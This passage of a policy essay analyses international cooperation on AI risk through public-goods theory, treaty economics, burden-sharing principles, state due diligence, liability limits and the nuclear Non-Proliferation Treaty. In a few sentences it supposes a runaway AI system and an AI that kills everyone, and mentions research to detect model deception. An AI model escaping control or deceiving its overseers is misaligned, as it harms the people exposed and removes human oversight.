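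Portugal was an exception. It had the second-smallest economy of the 14 but a defence budget of 7.7 per cent, and it was using its army for its own purposes, to fight an independence movement in Angola. Later researchers have generally treated defence spending as producing both shared and private benefits. On this view, the division of the burden shifts whenever an alliance's strategy, weapons or enemies change, and small allies do not always underpay.

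Contributions to NATO's shared depots and pipelines followed the opposite pattern. Members had agreed that each would pay a fixed percentage of whatever the alliance built, so when a small country paid, the others did too. The correlation between national income and the share of it contributed was −0.54, and Norway paid about seven times as much as the United States relative to its income. Part of the reason is that the facilities were in continental Europe and eventually became the property of their host countries. But the reversal supports Olson and Zeckhauser's advice to change the incentives instead of lecturing small allies about fairness. An AI inspectorate funded by voluntary gifts would probably be short of money, and fixed percentages would work better.

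AI agreements also differ from NATO because only countries that hold frontier AI can make the most valuable contribution. Tanzania cannot pause a frontier model it does not have. It can withhold money, staff, access for inspectors, or enforcement against smugglers, and withholding some of these matters much more than withholding others.

### The sum, the weakest and the best

Suppose three countries put 2, 5 and 9 units of effort into a common task. If only the total matters, as in cutting carbon emissions, they achieve 16. If the result depends on the weakest effort, as in wiping out a disease that could return from any country, they achieve 2. If the best effort is enough, as in deflecting an asteroid, they achieve 9. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) introduced the last two cases because earlier theory had assumed that efforts add up.

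Under the weakest-effort rule, a country that does less than the others immediately lowers its own safety, so it has little reason to shirk. Under the best-effort rule, a second country's work adds nothing unless it surpasses the first's. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) therefore predicted the least free riding in weakest-effort tasks and the most in best-effort ones, and its experiments strongly confirmed this. Yet widespread free riding need not be disastrous when one country's effort is enough. For example, a single rich country would probably deflect the asteroid, because it would gain more than the cost.

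Safety research is mostly a best-effort good. The research group AI Impacts (2016) puts the technical problem of controlling superintelligence in this class, which comes from the economist Scott Barrett. If one laboratory finds a reliable way to detect deception in a model and publishes it, every developer can use it. The countries with the best researchers and models will do most of the work, and others will be tempted to leave it to them. But the discovery protects nobody from a developer that ignores it, so putting research into practice depends on the weakest effort. Blomquist and colleagues also note that some safety methods make models more capable, which gives a government reason to keep them secret rather than publish them.

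A ban on dangerous training is what Barrett calls mutual restraint, a good that countries provide by not doing something. One violator can spoil it, as with a weakest-effort good. At first, only the few countries capable of such training matter, and restraint by the other 190 or so adds nothing. As training becomes cheaper, more countries become capable of it, and one that was irrelevant when it signed may be the likeliest to break the ban ten years later. According to Barrett, mutual restraint needs no common fund but is hard to enforce.

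Chip monitoring, which means keeping track of where AI chips are and what their owners do with them, changes from one class of public good to another once the chips are sold. As long as TSMC makes almost every leading chip, Taiwan could record nearly all new ones as they leave the factory, so monitoring at this stage is a best-effort good. After sale, a developer that wants to hide a training run will look for the country with the laxest inspectors, so the success of monitoring depends on the weakest effort. The total effort also matters to some extent, because a large training run needs many chips, and every data centre that inspectors can see makes such a run harder to hide.

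A poor country's inspections may be lax because it lacks money, in which case it is in rich countries' interest to pay for inspectors. Or the country may prefer lax inspections because it can sell secrecy. Barrett's examples of weakest-effort problems include shipowners who register their vessels in countries with looser rules, and data centres could move in the same way.

### Why treaties tend to be small or shallow

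No court can force a state to keep a treaty, so a treaty lasts only if every member prefers staying in to leaving. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) reached a discouraging conclusion about how much such treaties could achieve. An example from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) shows why. Ten identical countries can each pay to cut pollution. Each unit cut, wherever it is made, is worth 10 to every country, and each further unit costs more to cut than the last. A country acting alone cuts 40 units. Treaty members choose the cut that is best for them as a group, so they cut more as their number grows.

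| Treaty members | Net benefit to each member | Net benefit to each outsider | World total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 3,800 | 38,000 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 4,600 | 44,800 |
| 3 | 4,600 | 6,200 | 57,200 |
| 4 | 5,600 | 8,600 | 74,000 |
| 9 | 16,600 | 32,600 | 182,000 |
| 10 | 20,000 | – | 200,000 |

When the treaty has three members, a country outside it gets 6,200 and would get only 5,600 by joining, so it stays out. Each member gets 4,600 and would get the same if it left, so the three stay. Their treaty achieves about 12 per cent of the possible gain from cooperation.

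The number three depends on the assumptions that countries are identical, choose once, and neither pay nor punish one another except by cutting more or less. Under other assumptions about costs and benefits, a treaty could have anywhere from no members to all ten. Barrett also tried a version in which countries interact repeatedly but cannot make threats they would later prefer to abandon. Larger groups could then cooperate, but again mostly where little was at stake. In the FAO's figures for rich countries that jointly pay for conservation, up to 71 could sustain full cooperation when the total gain was 0.02, but only three when it was 1,823. Demanding treaties therefore tend to have few members, and those that nearly every country signs tend to require little more than the members would have done anyway.

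The prospects for an AI agreement are better than they look, because so few countries build frontier models. In this model, two countries on their own would both join. In practice, four countries have also managed to cooperate. The United States, Russia, Japan and Britain, which signed for Canada, agreed in 1911 to stop hunting fur seals at sea. The FAO's *International environmental agreements reconsidered* describes how the two countries with the breeding grounds gave the others part of each year's catch, and how any member could end the whole treaty if another cheated. For climate change, VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions* suggests negotiating only with the twenty or so largest emitters. A ban on dangerous AI training could start with even fewer countries, but monitoring chips after sale would eventually require more.

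### How the Montreal Protocol kept outsiders from gaining

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits the gases that destroy the ozone layer, such as the CFCs once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Its 1990 revision required members to give up 20 such substances almost entirely by the end of the century. The protocol seems to contradict Barrett, because its requirements were demanding and every member of the United Nations has since joined.

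The Montreal Protocol drew countries in partly by making it worse to stay out. Its members may not trade with non-members in CFCs or in products that contain them, so a country that stayed out would lose export markets and supplies. The limits also stop factories from moving to countries outside the treaty. The Chemical Weapons Convention uses trade limits too. In the ten-country example, a penalty of 2,000 on every outsider would raise the stable treaty's membership from three to five. Keeping all ten in would take a penalty of more than 12,600, because a lone outsider gets 32,600 but would get only 20,000 as a member.

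The protocol also set up a fund that pays poorer members' "incremental costs" of compliance, meaning what they spend beyond what they would have spent anyway. A country that cared more about cheap refrigerators than about ozone could then join without losing money, while the threat to trade made staying out expensive.

The Montreal Protocol addressed an unusually easy problem. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that taking part would bring the United States benefits of $3,575 billion at a cost of $21 billion. Even if no other country acted, the benefits would have been $1,373 billion, about 65 times the cost. The FAO concludes that the protocol may have achieved little more than countries would have done separately. That is persuasive for the United States, which had banned CFCs in spray cans in the 1970s, but less so for poor countries that made few of these gases and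 had other uses for their money. The protocol's fund and trade limits mattered most for these countries.

### What would have to hold for AI

First, the holders would have to believe that restraint benefits them. The American figures on ozone clearly showed such a benefit, but no government has a comparable estimate for AI. Trump thinks that whoever wins AI wins everything, which makes G in the first example enormous. Evidence of danger could change a holder's view, but mostly if its rival saw the same evidence and each could check the other's actions.

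The members would also need to control something that outsiders could not easily replace. For now, chips would meet this condition if Taiwan and the Netherlands were members. The threat to withhold chips would be strong against Brazil or Nigeria and weaker against China, which already makes some AI chips of its own, so it would work best on the countries least able to build a dangerous model. It would not stop anyone from running a model whose weights are already public. Chip companies and their governments would also have to accept lost sales, because the threat is not credible if carrying it out would hurt the members too much.

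Finally, the fund would have to be able to afford the compensation. A refrigerator factory can work out what a new coolant costs, and a ministry can do the same for inspectors or new encryption, but nobody can calculate how much growth a country loses if more capable AI arrives decades late. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a delay that could last that long, and acknowledges that it would sacrifice beneficial uses of AI. If the treaty left today's models on sale, poorer countries would lose less by joining, and the fund would owe them less.

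## Who ought to pay for a risk imposed on others

Rich countries paid for the Montreal Protocol's fund, which helped poor countries protect the ozone layer. Negotiators of an AI agreement would have to decide who pays into a similar fund. Philosophers have argued about the same problem in climate policy since the 1990s, and *Allocating the Burdens of Climate Action* lists the three principles that most of them now work with: those who caused the problem should pay in proportion to their contribution, those who benefited from the activities that caused it should pay in proportion to their benefit, or the wealthy should pay in proportion to their wealth.

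In *Global environment and international inequality*, Shue argued in 1999 that three commonsense principles all require rich industrial countries to bear the costs of climate change. Two of the principles are based on who caused the problem and who is able to pay, and the third is that nobody should have to fall below a decent minimum. For AI, the principles are more likely to assign the costs to different countries, because many countries are rich or benefit from AI but very few build it at the frontier.

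### The case for charging whoever causes the risk

Applied to AI, the argument for the first principle has four premises:

1. Companies that build frontier AI impose a risk on people in other countries.
2. The governments with authority over those companies could reduce the risk, and they let the work go ahead.
3. The people exposed have neither agreed to the risk nor received a fair return for it.
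4. Whoever imposes a risk on others without their agreement or a fair return should pay to reduce it and to repair any harm.

If all four premises are true, the companies and their governments should pay. Few people reject the fourth in everyday life. For example, someone who stores explosives next to a school has to pay for secure storage. The other three premises are more doubtful.

A developer may share responsibility for a harm with several others. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, imagines a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on a free model from Meta. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, the local company is fairly clearly responsible, but the law has not settled what Meta owes. In other cases, someone misuses a model deliberately. When a group apparently working for Russia used Claude to steal identity records in North Africa, the group was mainly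 to blame. Anthropic's share depends on what it could have foreseen and prevented at reasonable cost, and the American government's share depends on what it could have required of Anthropic. So the first premise holds, but it rarely makes a developer responsible for the whole harm.

Responsibility for AI risk is harder to divide than responsibility for carbon emissions. Page's *Climatic Justice and Atmospheric Burdens* describes a problem of causation in tracing pollution to the polluter, and AI risk adds the problem that it has no unit of measurement comparable to tonnes of carbon. The bill could be divided by computing power, which on Epoch AI's estimates would give the United States 72 per cent and China 10 per cent. But a careful company with many chips may create less danger than a careless one with few, and a charge on chips would give companies no reason to be careful.

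Someone who imposes a risk on others can owe them something even if no disaster has happened. A man who fires a gun over a crowded beach wrongs the bathers even if he misses, and they may demand that he stop, though he owes them something different from what he would owe if he had hit someone. For AI, one could in theory charge for the expected harm. If a model had one chance in a thousand each year of doing $50 billion of damage abroad, the charge would be $50 million a year. A sceptic who put the chance at one in a million would offer $50,000, and neither side could prove the other wrong. Precautions are easier to charge for because they have a price. For example, the hurried replacement of encryption is already costing other countries money.

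The third premise is the weakest, since many of the people exposed to AI's risks also gain from it. Clinicians in Nairobi made fewer mistakes with an American model than without one. If Kenya gains more from AI than it expects to lose, it is not obvious that anyone owes it anything. But a clinic that pays for a model has already paid for the benefit, so the developer cannot also count that benefit as compensation for the risk. The gains and losses also fall on different people. Better care for a patient in Nairobi does not compensate a farmer when criminals use AI to empty his bank account. This reply is weaker for models that anyone can download free, especially if the country's diplomats asked for them. Benefits should therefore reduce the compensation a country is owed, but not eliminate it.

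Some well-known objections to making polluters pay for climate change hardly apply to AI. Caney (2009) supports charging polluters but finds gaps in the principle, because many polluters are dead, some are too poor to pay, and nature may cause some of the warming. Neumayer (2000), in *In Defence of Historical Accountability for Greenhouse Gas Emissions*, would hold countries responsible for the emissions of earlier generations, partly because people living today enjoy the wealth those emissions produced. Frontier AI companies still exist, are rich and can be identified, though one that went bankrupt might be unable to pay.

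### Three countries and three bills

Suppose the United States, the United Arab Emirates and Kenya together have to raise $1 billion a year for AI safety. The example omits China for simplicity. The three economies produce roughly $30 trillion, $550 billion and $130 billion a year. The table uses invented figures of $300 billion, $15 billion and $1 billion for their benefits from AI.

| Who pays | United States | UAE | Kenya |
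|---|---|---|---|
| Whoever causes the risk | $1,000 million | 0 | 0 |
| Whoever benefits | $949 million | $47 million | $3 million |
| Whoever is able | $978 million | $18 million | $4 million |

The United States would pay about the same under each principle, so in this small group the choice matters mainly to the other two countries. The UAE has no company at the frontier, but an Abu Dhabi investment fund owns part of OpenAI, so the UAE would pay most under the principle that beneficiaries should pay. One could also argue that investors help cause the risk, which would make the UAE's zero in the first row wrong. But the same argument would apply to teachers in Ohio whose pension fund owns Microsoft shares, and the principle that those who cause the risk should pay would then no longer narrow down who owes money.

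Kenya would pay $4 million if each country gave the same share of its income. Under Shue's decent minimum, it would pay nothing, because its government could instead spend the money on people who lack clean water.

Once other rich countries join, the United States would pay only about a quarter of a worldwide bill based on income, and Europe and Japan would pay much of the rest. If countries instead paid only according to how much of the risk they caused, the United States and China would pay nearly all of it. American negotiators would therefore have an obvious reason to prefer ability to pay as the basis, and European negotiators to emphasize who caused the risk.

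A combination of principles is easier to defend than any single one. Testing and containing a model are part of the cost of building it, so the builder should pay for them, much as the Chemical Weapons Convention requires each country that has chemical weapons to pay for destroying them. But rich countries could share, according to their means, the cost of helping poor countries secure their hospitals, because the hospitals would need some of that protection even if every AI company closed.

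### The duty not to harm other countries

International law has no general rule that the causer pays, but it does give states a duty to prevent harm. That duty goes back to a dispute over a privately owned smelter at Trail, in British Columbia. In the 1920s and 1930s the smelter released sulphur dioxide that drifted over the border and damaged farms and forests in Washington State. Canada agreed to pay $350,000 for the early damage, and arbitrators awarded another $78,000 in 1938. In 1941 they ruled that no state may let anyone use its territory to cause serious injury by fumes in another state, if there is clear and convincing evidence of the injury. They also set limits on the smelter's future emissions.

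In 1949 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states, stated the duty more broadly. After British warships struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, the Court held that a state must not knowingly let its territory be used to violate the rights of other states. UNIDIR's *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute, draws two conditions from the ruling. The state must know about the danger, and it must have a real possibility of preventing or reducing it. The Court ordered Albania to pay Britain about £844,000, which Albania refused to do for more than forty years.

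The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, wrote a fuller version in 2001. Under its articles, a state must take "all appropriate measures to prevent significant transboundary harm" from hazardous activities on its territory, even lawful ones. The articles cover only harm caused by an activity's physical consequences, and states have never turned them into a treaty. In 2006 the Commission added principles on who should pay for harm when nobody broke the law.

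The International Court of Justice gave the fullest account of the duty so far in its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. An advisory opinion does not bind states, but it carries great weight. According to the court, the duty applies as soon as there is a risk of significant harm. It requires due diligence, which means a state must make its best efforts but need not succeed. The more likely and the more serious the harm, the greater the efforts must be.

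Due diligence requires a state to pass suitable laws, enforce them on private companies as well as public bodies, and seek the scientific information it needs to judge the danger. The state must assess risks before a dangerous activity begins, and sometimes notify and consult the countries that could be harmed. It must not ignore a plausible risk just because the science is unsettled. Rich states must do more than poor ones, but poor states are not fully exempt.

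If the same standard covered AI, the United States would need a law on testing powerful models, officials able to enforce it, and an assessment before each very large training run. It might also have to warn every government about the encryption weaknesses that it shared with Britain through classified channels, although such a warning would soon reach attackers too. If a thief stole a model from a company that followed strict rules, the United States would probably have met its duty, but it would have a much weaker defence if there were no rules.

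The opinion would help victims of AI in two ways. A state is responsible for its own failure to regulate a company, so a victim does not have to show that the company acted for the government. Several states can also be responsible for parts of the same damage. But although a state can break its duty without causing damage, it owes compensation only if there is "a sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between its failure and the victim's loss. To get compensation, Peru would have to show that better American rules would have kept a model away from the particular gang that attacked its hospital. The judges also found that the polluter-pays rule applies directly between states only if they have written it into a treaty.

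### Whether the duty reaches AI

It certainly covers some of the AI industry's ordinary pollution. *Extraterritorial Environmental Accountability of AI Data Centers* examined how the carbon emissions and scarce-water use of 247 data-centre projects fit into international environmental law. A power plant that serves a data centre is similar to a smelter, but the effects of a released model are much less like the original case.

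Lawyers disagree about how far the duty of due diligence extends. Ridings (2025), in *Due Diligence in International Law*, told European governments' legal advisers that it remains unclear which rights of other states trigger the duty, or what a "stringent" standard requires beyond an ordinary one. Ridings leads the International Law Commission's new study of the subject. If the duty belongs mainly to environmental law, it does not cover most harm from AI. A general duty of the kind the Corfu Channel judges described could well cover a cyberattack on another country's power company.

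The debate about cyberattacks suggests that an answer may come slowly. In 2015 government experts at the UN agreed that states should not knowingly allow cyberattacks from their territory, but only as a voluntary norm. UNIDIR reports that some states now consider it binding and others do not. Under the norm, a state need act only when it knows of an attack or another government has notified it in good faith, and it need not monitor everything on its networks. This may help against an attack running from a data centre in Virginia, but it helps much less when an American company published a model a year earlier and somebody now runs it in a third country.

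Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that states already have a legal duty to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. They rely on the human right to life and on the precautionary principle, under which uncertainty about a grave danger does not excuse inaction. They would also require developers to prove that their products are safe. In support, they cite a dissenting judge in New Zealand's 1995 case against French nuclear tests, who reasoned that whoever creates a danger usually holds most of the information about it. This also applies to AI companies, which know far more about their unreleased models than foreign ministries do.

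Critics reply that AI's benefits are certain and its existential risk speculative, so regulation should wait until governments know more. Druzin and colleagues answer that even Cass Sunstein, a leading critic of the precautionary principle, accepts a version of it for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. This answers the policy objection well, but the legal claim has other difficulties. In the ICJ's climate opinion, precaution guides how states apply their existing duties but does not create a new one. Human-rights treaties also mainly protect people within a state's own jurisdiction, which is why the European Court of Human Rights refused in 2024 to hear young Portuguese applicants' climate claims against 32 foreign governments.

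The UN human rights office has taken a more modest position in a report that asks states to assess, prevent and remedy risks whenever anyone designs, sells or uses AI, according to CADE's summary, *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle*. Sayapin (2026), in *International Law for a Fragile World*, thinks AI poses a more basic problem because it changes how harm happens and who can be held responsible for it. A duty to regulate foreseeable cyberattacks and physical damage looks defensible under present law, but a duty to halt dangerous research does not yet.

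Even a clear duty would need a court to enforce it. The International Court of Justice can decide a dispute only if both states accept its authority. The United States withdrew its general acceptance in the 1980s, and China does not generally accept the court's authority either. Kenya could therefore have an excellent case against either country but no court to hear it.

### What victims have received in practice

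Canada had about as strong a claim as a victim can hope for when the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954 broke up over the Northwest Territories in January 1978, scattering pieces of its nuclear reactor across a huge area of snow. Nobody doubted whose satellite it was, and both countries belonged to the 1972 Liability Convention, under which a state that launches an object into space must pay for any damage it does on the ground, even if nobody was careless. The search and clean-up cost Canada almost C$14 million. It claimed about C$6 million, leaving out expenses such as salaries that it would have paid anyway, and in 1981 the Soviet Union paid C$3 million without admitting liability.

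No such treaty covered the much larger Soviet accident at Chernobyl, where a reactor exploded in 1986 and contaminated much of Europe. The Soviet Union had not joined any convention on nuclear liability. No government brought a formal claim against it, and it paid other countries nothing.

The Marshall Islands had even less power, since the United States governed them on behalf of the UN when it tested 67 nuclear bombs there between 1946 and 1958. Fallout from the largest test, Castle Bravo in March 1954, reached the inhabited atolls of Rongelap and Utrik. The US Navy evacuated the islanders two to three days later, after many on Rongelap had suffered burns and vomiting. Fallout also covered the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, one of whom died that September. The United States paid Japan $2 million within a year, as a gift, without admitting legal liability.

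The Marshallese waited until 1986, when a treaty with the United States gave them independence and a $150 million fund in full settlement of all claims. A special tribunal then heard the victims and awarded about $96 million for cancers and other illnesses, of which the fund paid roughly three-quarters. The tribunal also awarded about $2.3 billion to the people of four atolls for the loss and contamination of their land. They received less than $4 million, under 0.2 per cent of the award, before the money ran out.

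The negotiators had fixed the size of the fund before anyone had assessed the damage. The United States rejected a request for more money, and American courts dismissed the islanders' suits because the treaty had settled the claims. American officials point out that their government has spent more than $600 million on the affected communities, including health care and resettlement. That is about a quarter of what the tribunal awarded.

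In 1973, Australia and New Zealand sued France at the International Court of Justice to stop its atmospheric nuclear tests in Polynesia, rather than to seek compensation. The Court told France to avoid tests that dropped fallout on either country while the cases were pending, but France did not appear in court and kept testing. In 1974, French leaders announced that future tests would take place underground. The Court held that this promise was binding and left nothing to decide, so it never ruled on whether the fallout had been unlawful. When France resumed underground testing in 1995, New Zealand returned to the Court, which dismissed its request because the first case had concerned only atmospheric tests.

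The suits still added to the political pressure that drove French testing underground. The Marshall Islands achieved less when they sued all nine nuclear-armed states in 2014 for failing to negotiate disarmament, which the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires of its members. Only Britain, India and Pakistan had accepted the Court's authority, so the other six cases did not proceed. In 2016 the judges dismissed the remaining three, finding that no legal dispute had existed when the islands sued. They split eight to eight in the British case, and the president's casting vote decided it.

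In the one claim that went fairly well, a treaty was already in place, the Soviet Union was clearly responsible, and it could easily afford the bill. A country harmed by AI today would have no treaty to rely on and might struggle to show which model was involved.

### When the damage is too large to repay

Better liability law could fill part of this gap. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), an American group that campaigns on AI risk, would make frontier developers pay for catastrophes even if they were not careless. It would apply if a model killed at least 100 people, seriously injured 500, significantly disrupted critical infrastructure or caused $1 billion in property damage. Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* argues that American courts could apply existing law on exceptionally dangerous activities to advanced AI. Under either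 approach, victims would not have to prove negligence, which is difficult, but foreign victims would still need an American court to accept their case.

Liability can only take what a company has, however. If a disaster with probability p does damage L, and the company has assets A, the most it can expect to pay is

p × (the smaller of A and L).

Suppose a company worth $50 billion runs a 1 per cent risk of doing $1 trillion of damage to others. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company expects to pay only $0.5 billion because it cannot pay more than it is worth. If it considers only its own liability, it will refuse to spend $1 billion on a precaution that would remove the risk.

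Insurance raises the limit somewhat. Tran describes how the US Price-Anderson Act of 1957 made operators of nuclear reactors buy private insurance up to about $60 million, with the federal government covering damage beyond that. The arrangement got reactors built, but Tran warns that for AI it could leave the profits with private companies and the losses with taxpayers. Private insurers also do best with risks that are foreseeable and limited, and a runaway AI system would be neither. An essay in Noema suggests that when a model does a small harm that could easily have been a large one, the developer should pay for the uninsurable risk the accident revealed as well as the harm itself. That would reward caution before a disaster happens, though a court would have to estimate the cost of a disaster that did not occur.

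None of these schemes works for a catastrophe that destroys the payer or leaves no claimants. After a nuclear war as large as the worst in the famine study, a judgment against the United States would be worth nothing. If an AI system killed everyone, nobody would be left to make a claim. For dangers of this size, the companies and their governments have to meet their obligations to other countries beforehand, through tests, inspections and the ability to stop a training run.

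## The nuclear bargain: restraint in exchange for technology, protection and a promise to disarm

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is the best-known attempt to settle such obligations before a catastrophe. Among its 191 members, the states without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them, and the five recognised nuclear-armed states promised them peaceful nuclear technology and disarmament talks in exchange. Many states without nuclear weapons also wanted protection from them. The treaty does not provide it, so nuclear-armed states offered it in separate promises.

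### A treaty that non-holders began

Ireland had no nuclear weapons when its foreign minister, Frank Aiken, first raised their spread at the United Nations in 1958. *The Aiken factor* (O'Driscoll, 2024) explains that Aiken saw disarmament was deadlocked and wanted a realistic first step. The General Assembly passed his "Irish resolutions" in 1959, 1960 and 1961. According to The Irish Times' *Disarmament discussions*, the 1961 resolution proposed an agreement under which nuclear states would not export weapons or know-how and other states would not make or acquire them. Both superpowers voted for the resolution, the first time they had voted the same way on arms control at the UN, according to the Irish Independent's *How Ireland helped avoid nuclear war*.

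Aiken's version offered non-holders neither technology nor disarmament. Each would gain mainly from its neighbours' restraint. The larger demands came from eight non-aligned states on the UN's disarmament committee in Geneva: Brazil, Burma, Egypt, Ethiopia, India, Mexico, Nigeria and Sweden. In November 1965 the UN General Assembly asked the committee for a treaty that had no loopholes, was a step towards disarmament and set "an acceptable balance of mutual responsibilities and obligations" between nuclear and non-nuclear powers. In August 1966 the eight sent the committee a memorandum asking for tangible steps to halt the arms race, with the treaty or soon after it.

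Later that year a delegate in a United Nations debate asked what the nuclear powers would do in return if other countries gave up nuclear weapons. The Soviet, American and British representatives had already said that the treaty was only a first step towards reducing their own arsenals. The draft that the superpowers presented in August 1967 mentioned disarmament only in its preamble, which creates no duties. Mexico proposed amendments the next month. Burr (2018), in *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Mexican Amendments*, traces the disarmament article to the fear among countries without nuclear weapons of being "frozen indefinitely into second class status". The superpowers accepted a duty to negotiate, but not a deadline or a list of weapons to cut.

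The eight might have won more if they had stayed together. Mexico suggested that they agree on a common position before the superpowers settled their draft, because the draft would be almost impossible to change afterwards. Egypt objected that the eight were not a separate committee and that each should speak for itself. The General Assembly approved the treaty in June 1968 by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions, according to *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1969). Of the eight, Brazil, Burma and India abstained, and India has never joined the treaty.

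### What each side promised

The table summarises the first six articles of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, using the text published by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office.

| Article | Nuclear-weapon states | Other members |
|---|---|---|
| I and II | Give nuclear weapons to nobody and help no non-holder to make them | Do not make or acquire nuclear weapons, or seek help in making them |
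| III | Have no duty to admit inspectors | Accept inspections of all their nuclear material |
| IV | May use nuclear energy peacefully, and must help others to do so if they can | Have the same right and the same duty |
| V | Offer cheap nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes | May ask for them |
| VI | Negotiate in good faith to end the arms race and disarm | Have the same duty |

Non-holders' promises are much easier to check than holders'. A non-holder must start negotiating an inspection agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) by the time it joins and bring it into force within 18 months. Article VI says only that talks on ending the arms race should succeed "at an early date". In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that the duty includes concluding disarmament talks, but holders can always reply that conditions are not yet right.

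Article IV does not specify amounts of technology or money. In the 1960s engineers hoped to dig canals and harbours with nuclear explosions, and Article V promised countries without nuclear weapons this service at a price that excluded research costs. The promise turned out to be worthless because fallout and cost ended the idea, and the test-ban treaty of 1996 would forbid such explosions. A country that gives up a capability in exchange for a share of its benefits takes the risk that those benefits never appear.

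The Non-Proliferation Treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China qualify. India, which tested a device in 1974, could join only by giving up its weapons. The date made the division between the two classes of member clear and permanent, because an amendment needs the consent of a majority of members, including all five nuclear-weapon states.

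The treaty also has a loophole of the kind the General Assembly had wanted to avoid. The United States keeps nuclear bombs in Germany and other allied countries, and argues that this is not a transfer as long as Americans control them. Countries without nuclear weapons have long objected. Russia has since stationed nuclear weapons in Belarus. *The NPT at a Crossroads* (2026), a collection from Pugwash, an organisation of scientists that works on disarmament, describes this as a consequence of leaving the matter ambiguous.

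### The lever that non-holders gave up in 1995

The NPT originally ran for 25 years. Its members then had to decide by majority vote whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. Members without nuclear weapons were the great majority, so they could have chosen another 25 years and made the next extension depend on what the nuclear-armed members had done by 2020.

In May 1995 the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty extended it indefinitely. The members with nuclear weapons and their allies had campaigned hard for this, and more than a hundred states had backed it before the decision. In return, the members without nuclear weapons received a stronger review process, a list of disarmament goals and a resolution calling for a Middle East free of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. No such zone exists in the Middle East. One of the disarmament goals was a test-ban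 treaty by 1996, which negotiators finished on time but which is still not in force. Another was to start talks immediately on banning the production of material for bombs, but those talks have never begun.

A fixed term would have had drawbacks for non-holders too. A country that expects its neighbour to be free of the treaty in 25 years has a reason to prepare, and such preparations could have started the arms races that the treaty was meant to prevent. But members could have chosen something between a single fixed term and permanence, such as successive periods that continued automatically unless a majority voted to stop. Members are left with the right to withdraw on three months' notice if "extraordinary events" endanger their supreme interests. That right gives little bargaining power to a country like Mexico, which does not want the bomb and would lose its neighbours' restraint by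 leaving.

### Promises of protection

A negative security assurance is a nuclear-armed state's promise not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against a state that has none. A positive assurance is a promise to help that state if another country uses or threatens to use nuclear weapons against it. Either kind can be legally binding or only political, and a later government can drop a political assurance without breaking a treaty.

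The first offer of protection was a political promise to help. In Resolution 255 of June 1968, the UN Security Council welcomed the intention of the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain to assist any non-nuclear member of the NPT that was attacked or threatened with nuclear weapons. The help would go through the Council, where each of the three had a veto, so the promise gave no protection against any of them. India, which worried about China, abstained.

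The five holders later gave negative assurances, which are promises not to use nuclear weapons against non-holders. The Council noted their statements in Resolution 984 in April 1995, six days before the extension conference opened. China made its promise without exceptions. The other four made an exception for a non-holder that attacked them or their allies together with a nuclear-armed state. Many non-holders wanted a treaty with no exceptions and still do not have one.

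The closest they have come is in nuclear-weapon-free zones, regions whose states jointly ban the weapons from their territory. Each of the five main zone treaties has a protocol in which the nuclear-weapon states promise not to use or threaten nuclear weapons against its members. A holder that ratifies the protocol is legally bound by it. Kane and Opatowski (2025), in *The Role of Extraregional States in the Middle East WMD-Free Zone*, list the ratifications:

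| Zone | Holders that have ratified the promise not to attack |
|---|---|
| Latin America and the Caribbean | All five |
| South Pacific | All except the United States |
| Africa | All except the United States |
| Central Asia | All except the United States |
| South-East Asia | None |

That makes 17 of a possible 25 ratifications. The South-East Asian protocol has failed so far because it would cover the whole zone, including waters far from the coast where the holders' navies operate, and because some members of the zone reject the conditions that holders want to attach. Holders have attached conditions to other protocols. Some reserve the right to reconsider if another party breaks the treaty, and they made such statements even about the Latin American protocol, which forbids reservations. Still, Kane and Opatowski argue that these protocols go beyond what holders have promised in any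 other forum. Latin American states won theirs by acting as a region, before the NPT existed.

All these promises cover only nuclear attack. The United States and Israel have bombed Iran, a non-nuclear member of the NPT, with conventional weapons. Pugwash warns that other governments will conclude that states without nuclear weapons are exposed to attack, while states that have them seem to be shielded. Iran is a difficult example because it had broken its inspection commitments.

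### Ukraine and the Budapest Memorandum

When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, Ukraine was left with roughly 1,900 long-range nuclear warheads, the third-largest arsenal in the world. It agreed to send them to Russia and join the NPT. In return it received American money, Russian fuel for its power reactors, and the Budapest Memorandum, which the United States, Britain and Russia signed with it on 5 December 1994.

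The memorandum contains both kinds of assurance. The three promised to respect Ukraine's borders, not to use force against it except in self-defence, and not to use nuclear weapons against it. They also promised to seek immediate help from the Security Council if Ukraine suffered aggression or a threat of aggression "in which nuclear weapons are used". They would consult if questions arose about these commitments. American negotiators insisted on the English word "assurances" because "guarantees" would have suggested a duty to fight.

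Russia plainly broke its promises to respect Ukraine's borders and refrain from force when it annexed Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022. The United States and Britain had promised much less, and they kept their promises. They sought action in the UN Security Council, where Russia used its veto, and later sent weapons and money. Ukraine asked for consultations in 2014, but Russia did not attend. Lawyers disagree about whether the memorandum is a binding treaty, but the UN Charter already prohibited Russia's aggression, so binding language alone would probably have made little difference.

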